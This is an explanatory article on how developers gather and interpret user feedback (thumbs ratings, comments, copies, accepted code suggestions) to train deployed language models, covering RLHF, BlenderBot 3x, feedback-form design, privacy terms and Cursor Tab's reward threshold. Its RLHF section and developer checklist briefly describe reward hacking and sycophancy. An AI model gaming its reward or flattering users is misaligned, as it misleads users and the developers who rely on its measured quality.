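# Categories of user feedback used to train and improve deployed language models

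## What counts as user feedback and how preference training works

User feedback is any evidence from people using a deployed AI model about how good its answers were. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use it to find faults, compare versions of a model and train new ones. Annotator feedback, by contrast, comes from people who are paid to judge answers under written instructions. Users ask real questions and give feedback without being paid for each judgement. But most users never rate an answer, those who do share no standard, and some deliberately give misleading feedback.

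A single exchange can yield several pieces of evidence. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a database command that removes inactive accounts, and the chatbot's command omits the condition limiting it to those accounts, so running it would empty the table. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this faulty command to illustrate an answer with a crucial detail missing. The user clicks the thumbs-down button and doesn't copy the command. The user then writes that it would delete everybody, that it needs a condition on the status column, and that a comment explaining each line would be nice. The same message also asks what a database index is.

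The thumbs-down records disapproval without a reason. The uncopied command is weaker evidence of disapproval, since people can read a good command and type it themselves. The message contains the most information, and its parts should be treated differently. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a test to distinguish them, based on all the answers that would fully satisfy the original request. If every such answer must have the property the user mentions, the remark is a needed correction, which they label Fix. If only some of them have it, the remark is an optional refinement, or Spec. A remark that is ambiguous, conflicts with the request or asks for something else is labeled Null, and the model learns nothing positive from it. By that test, the missing condition is a Fix, the line-by-line comments are a Spec and the question about indexes is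 a Null. The hard part is judging what the original request already implied, which a language model does in their system.

Some feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the complaint reflects their own diet. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether negative feedback from real conversations should apply to every future user with the same question. The model judged that it should in 47.9% of cases, and a human reviewer who checked 165 of the model's decisions found 86.1% of them correct. If that estimate is roughly right, about half of all complaints should not be applied to every user who asks the same question.

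### Explicit, behavioural and conversational feedback

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback, which comes after the system has acted, from prompts, which try to steer an answer before it exists. In conversation, a single message often contains both, as the question about indexes shows.

Explicit feedback is a rating, reaction, comment, report or choice that a user gives through a control made for that purpose. The user means it as a judgement, but it may be unclear whether they are judging accuracy, tone or a refusal to help.

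Behavioural feedback is an action that users take for their own ends, such as copying an answer or keeping an edit, and from which a developer infers satisfaction. The inference runs much better in one direction than in the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the observed signal as a product:

Y = Y* × T

Here Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act at all. Y is 1 only when Y* and T are both 1. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. People copy facts they have looked up but rarely copy small talk, so a developer who counted every uncopied answer as a failure would teach the model that small talk is bad. Behavioural signals can be very fine-grained. Chang, Gomez and colleagues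 (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse positions and webcam estimates of gaze about ten times a second while crowdworkers read chatbots' answers.

Conversational feedback appears in the user's next message, such as a correction, a rephrased request or thanks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, count as feedback any part of a user's message that refers to part of the model's last response, and they sort it into five categories. Conversational feedback can include details that a button can't record. But someone has to find it first, because users write these messages to get a better answer, not to label data.

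Feedback of any kind can also be classified by polarity, which is whether it is positive or negative, regardless of its content. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" This is negative feedback whose content is that the plot lacks a label. One message can also have both polarities, such as praise followed by a request to continue from step 17. Liu and colleagues found that 5 of 443 messages fit more than one category, and they used a fixed order of priority to give each a single label.

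Negative feedback varies in detail. The user with the dangerous database command might write only "wrong", say that the command deletes every account, or supply the missing condition. Each of these gives a developer more information than the one before.

Feedback may also rate one answer, as a thumbs-up does, or compare answers. A click on the better of two answers ranks them but doesn't show whether either was good. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) treats the two separately because different training methods need different forms. Finally, feedback may cover one turn or a whole session. A complaint at the end of a coding agent's long job doesn't show which step went wrong.

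### "Implicit" has no fixed meaning

Research papers often divide feedback into "explicit" and "implicit", but they disagree about where the line falls. "Implicit" has a settled use in work on search engines and recommender systems, where developers have long trained on clicks. Chatbots offer few links to click, so researchers have stretched the term to cover the other signals they had. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, applies it to heart reactions, which users add on purpose through a menu. Liu and colleagues apply it to follow-up messages, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) call the same messages explicit and keep "implicit" for when the user silently moves on to the next question. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) follows Liu and colleagues in calling follow-up messages implicit.

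| Work | What "implicit" covers there | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Heart reactions | Explicit |
| Liu and colleagues | Corrections, rephrasings, thanks | Conversational |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) | Moving on without comment | Behavioural |
| Sharma and colleagues | Clicks, skips, time spent on a page | Behavioural |
| Wang and colleagues | Clicks, copies, skips, shares and also likes | Behavioural, apart from likes |
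| Chang and colleagues | Mouse movement and gaze, but also edits and replies | Behavioural and conversational |

This matters when a reader applies a result from one paper to another. Liu and colleagues conclude that "implicit" feedback is a noisy training signal, but their evidence is about written replies, so it does not directly apply to hearts or copied text.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

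Preference training adjusts a model to give answers that people are likely to prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known account of it is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen example answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and then trained GPT-3 on those answers.

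Next the contractors compared. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked several answers from the model, and every ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in this form:

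P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives the complete database command 2.0 and the faulty one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the complete command is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the judge preferred the complete command and 1.70 if the judge preferred the faulty one. Training on many pairs adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the judges' choices as closely as they can.

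The last stage trains the policy, which is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing answers. It writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as an anchor. In its usual form the training maximises the average of

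r(x, y) − β × log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability under the policy and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start must earn 0.23 of extra reward to pay for the change.

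The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy whose answers differ greatly from those can score well without being helpful. Raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning now switch the penalty off, but their rewards come from checks such as whether a final answer is correct. No similar check can establish whether a response served the user well, so the case for a penalty looks stronger when users supply the reward.

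The method worked well for InstructGPT. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Most of the prompts came from users trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, but contractors judged the answers.

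Replacing contractors' verdicts with users' creates a problem at the comparison stage, because a thumbs-down marks a single answer as bad, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula requires a judgment that one answer is worse than another. A developer can build a pair, for instance from the faulty database command and the one the chatbot gave after the correction, or train the reward model to predict a yes-or-no label for each answer separately. Other methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns directly from preference pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, which is closer to what users provide.

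### From the Self-Feeding Chatbot to BlenderBot 3x

The idea of learning from conversations after release predates ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes the Self-Feeding Chatbot, a small-talk program that gathered training examples as it talked. At each turn, it estimated from the conversation how satisfied the other person was. If the estimate was above a threshold, it stored the person's reply as an example to imitate. If not, it apologised, asked "What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The researchers then retrained it on both.

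They tested it on picking the right reply out of 20 candidates. With a base of 20,000 examples from human conversations, the harvested data raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the full 131,000, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Each answer to the chatbot's question was worth roughly three times as much as each imitated reply. Training on the chatbot's own replies lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%, even when the estimated satisfaction was high.

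The "users" in this experiment were crowdworkers told to chat naturally, so it is better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how the public behaves. Imitating the other person also suits small talk, where both sides play the same role, but makes little sense for an assistant, whose users mostly write instructions.

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes the aim as continually improving the model from real conversations, by training it in successive large batches rather than updating it live. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could pick a reason such as "off topic" or "nonsensical".

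*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor, BlenderBot 3x, and draws on more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 instances of feedback. About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. Crowdworkers re-judged a sample of the messages that users had rated. They called 89.7% of the liked messages good, against 82.5% of those without feedback, so a thumbs-up carried some information, but not much. They also judged 53.2% of the messages marked "nonsensical" to be good.

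A reward model trained on 94,428 user ratings reached 80.7% accuracy, or 82.0% after dropping users whose ratings too often contradicted the model's predictions. A model trained on about a quarter as many crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the user ratings to those labels raised accuracy only slightly, to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker labels, because crowdworkers also labelled the test set.

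In trials on a smaller model, the team found no significant gain from training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training a reward model on those ratings and using it to label all the chatbot's messages worked much better, probably because this added labels for the many messages nobody had rated and reduced the effect of careless ratings. In the final evaluation, judges rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. BlenderBot 3x was trained on both user conversations and paid labels, so this result doesn't show what the users' ratings would have achieved alone.

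### The order of work for a developer

1. Choose the signal. Han and colleagues look for one that is plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.
2. Collect it lawfully and in context. Tell users that their data may train models, remove personal information, and store each piece of feedback with the conversation and the model version that produced the answer. OpenAI also capped the number of prompts from any one user when it trained InstructGPT.
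3. Sort the feedback by kind, polarity and content, and separate corrections that hold for everyone from personal taste.
4. Check the labels. Have people read a sample, measure how often they agree with the automatic labels, and look for users who rate carelessly or in bad faith.
5. Turn the labels into training data of the form the method requires: example answers for supervised fine-tuning, single marked answers for KTO, pairs for DPO or a Bradley-Terry reward model.
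6. Train, with a limit on drift and with separate rewards for whatever users do not reliably reward, such as safety.
7. Test the new model on people whose data played no part in training, then in an A/B test, which gives users different versions at random and compares the results. Look for reward hacking and for sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.
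8. Collect again after release. Hancock and colleagues got slightly more from feedback on the chatbot's current mistakes than from the same amount of feedback on an older version.

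## Ratings, comments, reports and comparisons that users are asked for

Most chatbots have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. The thumbs-down often opens a list of reasons and a comment box, and some products have a separate way to report harmful or illegal content. People who use these controls know that they are giving feedback, so it is called explicit feedback. It is harder to interpret than it looks, because each control captures only part of what the user thought and its design affects who uses it.

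Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found feedback controls in 32 of them.

### What each control records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives the developer one of two values without a reason, and what it rates may be unclear. When Frik and colleagues showed people a feature that produced a single piece of content, some took the thumbs to be about that content and others about the feature as a whole. Users also sometimes press the wrong thumb. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user complained of doing this for about the fifth time, with no way to change the rating. A finer scale doesn't obviously help. Frik and colleagues' testers were unsure what a five-star scale was meant to rate, and one objected to "too many shades of gray".

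Emoji reactions are even more ambiguous. Meta's researchers have trained models on heart reactions, but a heart may mean that an answer was correct, kind or funny. Hearts are also rare, so a developer can learn almost nothing from the lack of one.

Developers add lists of reasons to find out what a thumbs-down meant. The lists change often. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT opened a comment box with a few checkboxes in May 2023 and a set of categories a year later. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* describes a trial from July 2024 in which users could tap a reason in the chat and find the longer form behind "More options". In another forum thread, *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, a user pointed out that the list now had an option for laziness. Claude has a drop-down menu of issue types and a text field, according to Guideflow's tutorial *How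 to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*.

The table compares lists from several sources, including OpenAI's instructions for reporting content in ChatGPT and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, which each include one reason. The others come from MobileAction's *Give feedback on responses*, for a marketing-software assistant, Didask's *Rate AI Responses*, for a training platform, and the documentation for Oracle's Digital Assistant. The last row covers a prototype that Frik and colleagues tested for eBay.

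| Product | Reasons a user can pick |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Safety or legal concern, among others |
| Gemini | Offensive / unsafe, among others |
| MobileAction | Wrong or incomplete answer; misread request; slowness or bugs; safety or legal problem; tone or style; other |
| Didask | Incorrect, incomplete, off-topic and too verbose, among others |
| Oracle | Inaccurate; inappropriate; irrelevant; other |
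| eBay prototype | Inaccurate or unrealistic; not what I was looking for; technical problem; offensive or inappropriate; stereotyping or bias; harmful or unsafe; legal or copyright issue; privacy issue |

These lists categorize the same complaint differently. The faulty database command from the previous section lacked the condition that would have limited the deletion, so a Didask user would probably pick "incomplete". MobileAction has one option for both incorrect and incomplete answers. Oracle has no option for incompleteness, so a user there might pick "inaccurate". MobileAction also accepts only one reason per answer, while Didask accepts several. Counts are therefore not comparable between products, or within one product before and after its list changes.

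The reasons users give can still be useful for training. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of non-factual answers, along with labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5. But a user's reason is an opinion and can be wrong. In the BlenderBot 3x data, crowdworkers judged more than half of the messages marked "nonsensical" to be good.

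A written comment can include details that a list can't, such as which condition was missing. But somebody has to read and sort the comments, and small details of wording change what people write. When Frik and colleagues tried the label "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)", some testers concluded that the box was only for problems missing from the list. A developer would then get a ticked reason with no explanation and a comment about something else.

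Reports of harmful content are allegations, and the companies route them differently. ChatGPT users can select "Safety or legal concern" as a reason for a thumbs-down. Gemini users can mark an answer as unsafe in the ordinary form, but they report legal problems through a separate menu. OpenAI also accepts reports about advertisements, shared links and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). A developer should keep those separate from complaints about the model's answers. Some reports change the product without any training. For example, OpenAI staff may review a reported web domain and apply a filter so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on it. A low number of reports is weak evidence that harm is rare. Some of Frik and colleagues' testers, when given a serious problem to report, looked for another way to report it because they thought the thumbs were just a vote.

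Comparisons come in two forms. In May 2023, ChatGPT users who regenerated an answer could mark the new one as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes displayed two answers and asked users to choose one. Both forms produce the preference pairs used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, although the basic version of that model can't represent a rating of "the same". The regeneration ratings are biased because people mostly ask for a second answer when the first has disappointed them. With side-by-side answers, the company chooses when to ask, so it can sample ordinary requests too. Neither form shows why the user preferred one answer, and the developer can't be sure that the user read both to the end.

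### Frik and colleagues' study of feedback design

Frik and colleagues compared 32 products. Ten were dedicated AI tools, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, five were shopping features, eleven were features of other websites and apps, and six belonged to eBay, which funded the study. They described each product on 16 dimensions. These covered where the feedback control sits, the words around it, including hover text, what the feedback is about, which formats and reasons the control offers, and whether harm, bias and accuracy are among the reasons. They also covered whether details are optional, what confirmation appears after a positive or negative rating, and whether users can undo a rating, can learn more about the process, or must log in.

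Nearly all the products asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback or for as much detail about it. Few let users rate an image or a whole chat. The lists of reasons always covered the quality of the answer, but only sometimes bias, offence or harm. Phone and web versions often differed for no good reason. Some products took both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on the phone, so a developer who pooled the two would see the approval rate fall whenever more people used their phones.

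Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, product managers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three products from a set of twelve. They scored 11 usability rules on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The rules covered:

- how easy the control is to find, and how easy the form is to get through
- whether the wording is clear, and whether users can tell what will happen to their feedback
- whether users have a reason to bother, and help if they need it
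- whether the form is free of clutter and consistent across devices
- whether users can back out, and can see that their feedback has arrived
- whether the form invites complaints about ethical problems as well as errors

Dedicated AI tools and shopping features got similar scores. The evaluators found that legal reports usually took the most steps, that some forms sent a reason as soon as a user tapped it, and that most products did not indicate who would see the feedback or how the company would use it.

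In the last stage, 13 American eBay users aged 36 to 70 tried a clickable prototype in one-hour video interviews. Each imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and thought aloud while reporting it. Everyone noticed thumb icons below the answer, but some missed thumb icons laid over an image. Most didn't realise they could pick several reasons. People who chose "stereotyping or bias" also chose "offensive or inappropriate", and they took "unsafe" to mean physical danger. Many doubted they could recognise a copyright or privacy violation.

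Frik and colleagues therefore recommend merging categories into "offensive or biased", "inappropriate or harmful" and "potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". This makes the form easier but the reports less useful to the developer, because a slur and a skewed product recommendation need different fixes. The evidence for merging is also weak, since the researchers spread ten scenarios over 13 people and few can have dealt with the one about bias.

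The rest of their advice is mostly practical:

- Put high-contrast thumbs directly below the answer, with a bold label such as "Share feedback".
- Accept a thumb on its own. If a reason or comment looks compulsory, some people will leave without submitting even the vote.
- Offer six to eight reasons for positive and for negative ratings, let users choose several, and put "Other" last. Keep the reasons about harm even if people rarely pick them.
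- Provide a medium-sized comment box that is clearly open to any comment.
- Add a separate "Report a problem" route for serious harm, legal complaints and bugs.
- Show that the feedback has arrived, let users withdraw it for five to ten seconds, and accept one form per answer.
- Use the same form and wording on phones and the web.
- Explain beside the submit button what data goes with the feedback, who can see it and how the company will use it.

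The researchers suggest moving frequently used reasons to the top of the list, but this could backfire. People may pick a reason partly because it comes first, in which case its position would increase its lead. Reordering also makes comparisons with earlier data unreliable.

Two of the four authors work for eBay and an eBay grant supported the other two, though the outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests. A bigger limitation is that the study tested usability, and nobody trained a model on feedback from the new form or checked whether its labels were more accurate. The results are good evidence of what people can find and understand, but much weaker evidence of what makes good training data.

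### Why people rarely explain what went wrong

Even a well-placed comment box works only if users can describe the problem. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about the feedback they give chatbots in conversation. Eleven used chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, used them for simpler tasks such as factual questions and clothing recommendations.

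The researchers analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, which are to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as necessary. They found that chatbots and users both break these rules, and that one side's failures encourage the other's. They describe four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user restarts the chat or does the work alone instead of correcting it.
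- Verifiability: the chatbot invents facts or sources, and the user, short of time, skims the answer or copies it unchecked.
- Communication: the chatbot doesn't ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the problem into words. One participant knew what was wanted but didn't "have the right adjectives".
- Informativeness: the chatbot does too little or too much, and the user replies with something like "try again".

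The difficulty of verifying answers is the barrier that matters most for anyone who trains on ratings, because users can give a thumbs-up to an answer they haven't checked. Lack of awareness was also a barrier, since four of the five less experienced participants hadn't known they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that added extra controls to an unmodified GPT-4o. Users could highlight a passage in green or red and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel of clarifying questions generated by the model. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on each task.

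| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages tied to the goal of the task | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Messages specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Messages worded clearly | 77.6% | 84.9% (difference not significant) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of the final text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, highlighting shows where the fault in an answer is. A red mark on the one dangerous line of a database command would be far more useful than a thumbs-down on the whole answer. The gain in length is harder to interpret because the system added the highlighted passages to the user's message, which may account for some of the extra characters. Better feedback also took more effort. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and they didn't rate the resulting text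 much higher. The participants were volunteers from technology companies and universities, so the general public might use such controls less.

### Who answers, and how the control changes the sample

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 62.9% had judged a regenerated answer and 29.0% had written a comment. These percentages are far too high for ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers were looking for people who gave feedback, so they recruited partly on AI forums and screened paid participants with a question about it. The ranking of the three controls is more trustworthy.

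Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, with Cramér's V values of 0.166 and 0.154 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or to report on their own use of the tool. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Among those who had given no feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could (34.6%).

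Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface steers people toward quick, individual judgements of performance and away from wider concerns. The survey results are consistent with this but can't prove it, because the respondents all used much the same interface and may have cared more about performance anyway.

The design of a rating control can distort the approval rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, always correctly. The developer receives nine thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, a disapproval rate of 36% for a model that fails 10% of the time. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up more noticeable and users then rate 2% of the good answers, disapproval falls to 22%, although the model hasn't changed. A developer should therefore log changes to the control along with changes to the model, and avoid comparing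 approval rates across a redesign.

Account rules also exclude some users from the sample. Google accepts ratings of Gemini only from signed-in users, and people with school accounts can't add comments. The owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can switch ratings off for everyone in the organisation.

### What a click sends and permits

A rating can also allow a company to train on a conversation that it would not otherwise use. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and its page of the same name for business customers, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. For Meta AI, it relies on a copy of Meta's objection form that Keshwani posted in 2025 as *Object to your information being used for AI at Meta*.

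| Product | Does the company train on unrated chats? | What does a rating permit? | How long does it keep rated chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out | Training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Not stated |
| ChatGPT, business, and OpenAI's API | No, unless the organisation opts in | API customers can opt in by giving feedback in OpenAI's Playground | Not stated |
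| Claude, individuals | If the user allows it | Storing the whole conversation and training on it | Up to 5 years |
| Claude, business and API | No | The same as for individuals | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini, personal accounts | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | With the setting off, use of the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years |
| Meta AI | Yes, unless the user objects | Unclear | Unclear |

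OpenAI states explicitly that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can override a user's opt-out from training. But the version of its page on the company's main website, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, doesn't mention this.

Anthropic separates a rated conversation from the user's identity before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. It may also use conversations that its safety systems have flagged, whether or not anyone has rated them. Its help page describes training on ordinary chats as something users choose to allow. However, the policy tracker ConductAtlas, in *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, reads the company's terms as permitting training by default, with a setting to turn it off. It adds that a rated conversation remains available for training even if the user turns the setting off. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*,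 the company keeps chats for 30 days if the user hasn't allowed training, but keeps rated ones for up to five years. Anthropic says it doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, but the help page doesn't explain what happens if someone rates an answer in one.

Google collects more of a user's other data along with feedback. With "Keep activity" off, Google normally holds Gemini chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them, although it may turn them into anonymised data for improving its services. If the user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and content from connected apps, and trained reviewers look at this material. So a user who asks Gemini about a private email and rates the answer may also send Google the email. Anthropic, by contrast, excludes raw content from connected services unless the user has copied it into the chat.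 When a user gives a thumbs up or down in Google's notebook product, Google also collects the user's sources and any linked Gemini chats, even with activity saving off, according to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*.

Meta promises in its form that, after a person objects, it won't use their interactions with its AI features to develop its models. It is unclear how that promise applies to an answer the person has rated.

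These terms probably put some people off. Key Discussions' *Assume that "How is Claude doing this session?" is a privacy loophole* describes its author paying extra for a ChatGPT business account for privacy, and never using the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons because of the training clause. OpenAI lists that clause under its services for individuals, so the worry may be misplaced, but OpenAI still loses the ratings. By contrast, most of Frik and colleagues' 13 testers weren't very concerned about anonymity, but they were thinking about shopping, and someone who has asked a chatbot about an illness has more to lose. Ratings may therefore under-represent sensitive conversations.

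Developers who want a rating to count as informed consent also have to consider when the privacy notice appears. In the products where Frik and colleagues found a notice, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and some products had already sent the rating by then.

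## Signals from what users do: accepted suggestions, kept edits and return visits

Few users rate an AI model's answers, but all of them respond in some way, even if they only close the window. Developers log these actions as behavioural feedback. Coding assistants produce the most, because the editor can record what happened to each piece of code. For example, Zed's *Agent Metrics* lists what one editor records when someone uses an AI agent: which agent it was, how long it took, how many lines of code were involved and whether the user accepted the edits.

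### What developers log and how it can mislead them

Each action below has a usual interpretation and at least one innocent explanation that would mislead a developer who trained on it.

| Action | Usual interpretation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | It was right | The user wanted to read it in place, then deleted it |
| Rejecting or ignoring a suggestion | It was wrong | The user was typing and never looked at it |
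| Keeping an edit | The code works | Nobody has run it yet |
| Undoing an edit | The code was bad | The user changed their mind about the feature |
| Copying an answer | It was useful | The user pasted it into another chatbot to check it |
| Regenerating an answer | The first one was poor | The user wanted more ideas for a name |
| Switching model | The first model failed | The user had reached a usage limit |
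| Leaving | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |
| Returning | The user is satisfied | The user's employer pays for no other assistant |

Developers often have to infer that a user rejected a suggestion. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, analysed logs from GitHub Copilot, which recorded a rejection whenever the programmer went on typing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source training system that treats a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if they are still reading it. It is safer to record dismissed and ignored suggestions separately, as GitHub does in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026).

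Acceptance also depends on what the user is doing. Mozannar and colleagues had data on 1,096 suggestions from 21 programmers, who had reviewed their sessions and labelled their activity at each point, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. A model predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy without these labels and 83.6% with them. Ordinary logs don't contain this information, so a trainer who relies on them will credit or blame the suggestion for much that depended on what the user was doing.

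Acceptance rates also vary with users' experience. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz reports that junior developers are more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers are more likely to accept code from agents. ITPro's *GitHub* gives Copilot acceptance rates of 28.9% in users' first three months and 32.1% in the next three, and attributes the rise to growing familiarity. A change in acceptance rate over time may therefore reflect a change in the users rather than the model.

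### Cursor Tab: when a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and Tab is its autocomplete model. As the user types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trained the model in 2025 on users' reactions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company had many reactions to use. Unwanted suggestions were a problem because they distract people, and sometimes no model could know what the user will do next.

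One solution is to filter suggestions before showing them. Copilot used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Mozannar and colleagues tested a more elaborate filter on 168,807 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They estimated that it could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and that the programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Cursor instead trained the model that makes the suggestions to offer none when a suggestion was unlikely to succeed.

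To do this, Cursor needed a reward that made silence the better choice in doubtful cases. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for suggesting is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average and is worth showing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection:

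(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t

The chance of acceptance above which a suggestion is worth making depends only on the ratio of the reward for acceptance to the penalty for rejection. Rewards of 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection set this threshold at 50%. With no penalty for rejection, the threshold is zero, so a model trained that way would learn to suggest something at every opportunity.

Choosing t means deciding how much a distraction costs. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold from the user's time:

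t = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to correct it after accepting it)

Suppose a suggestion appears without delay and takes 3 seconds to check, writing the code takes 15 seconds, and correcting an accepted suggestion takes 3. The threshold is then 3/(15 − 3), or 25%. In practice these times are hard to predict. The study's best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so a developer will probably have to pick a threshold and test it.

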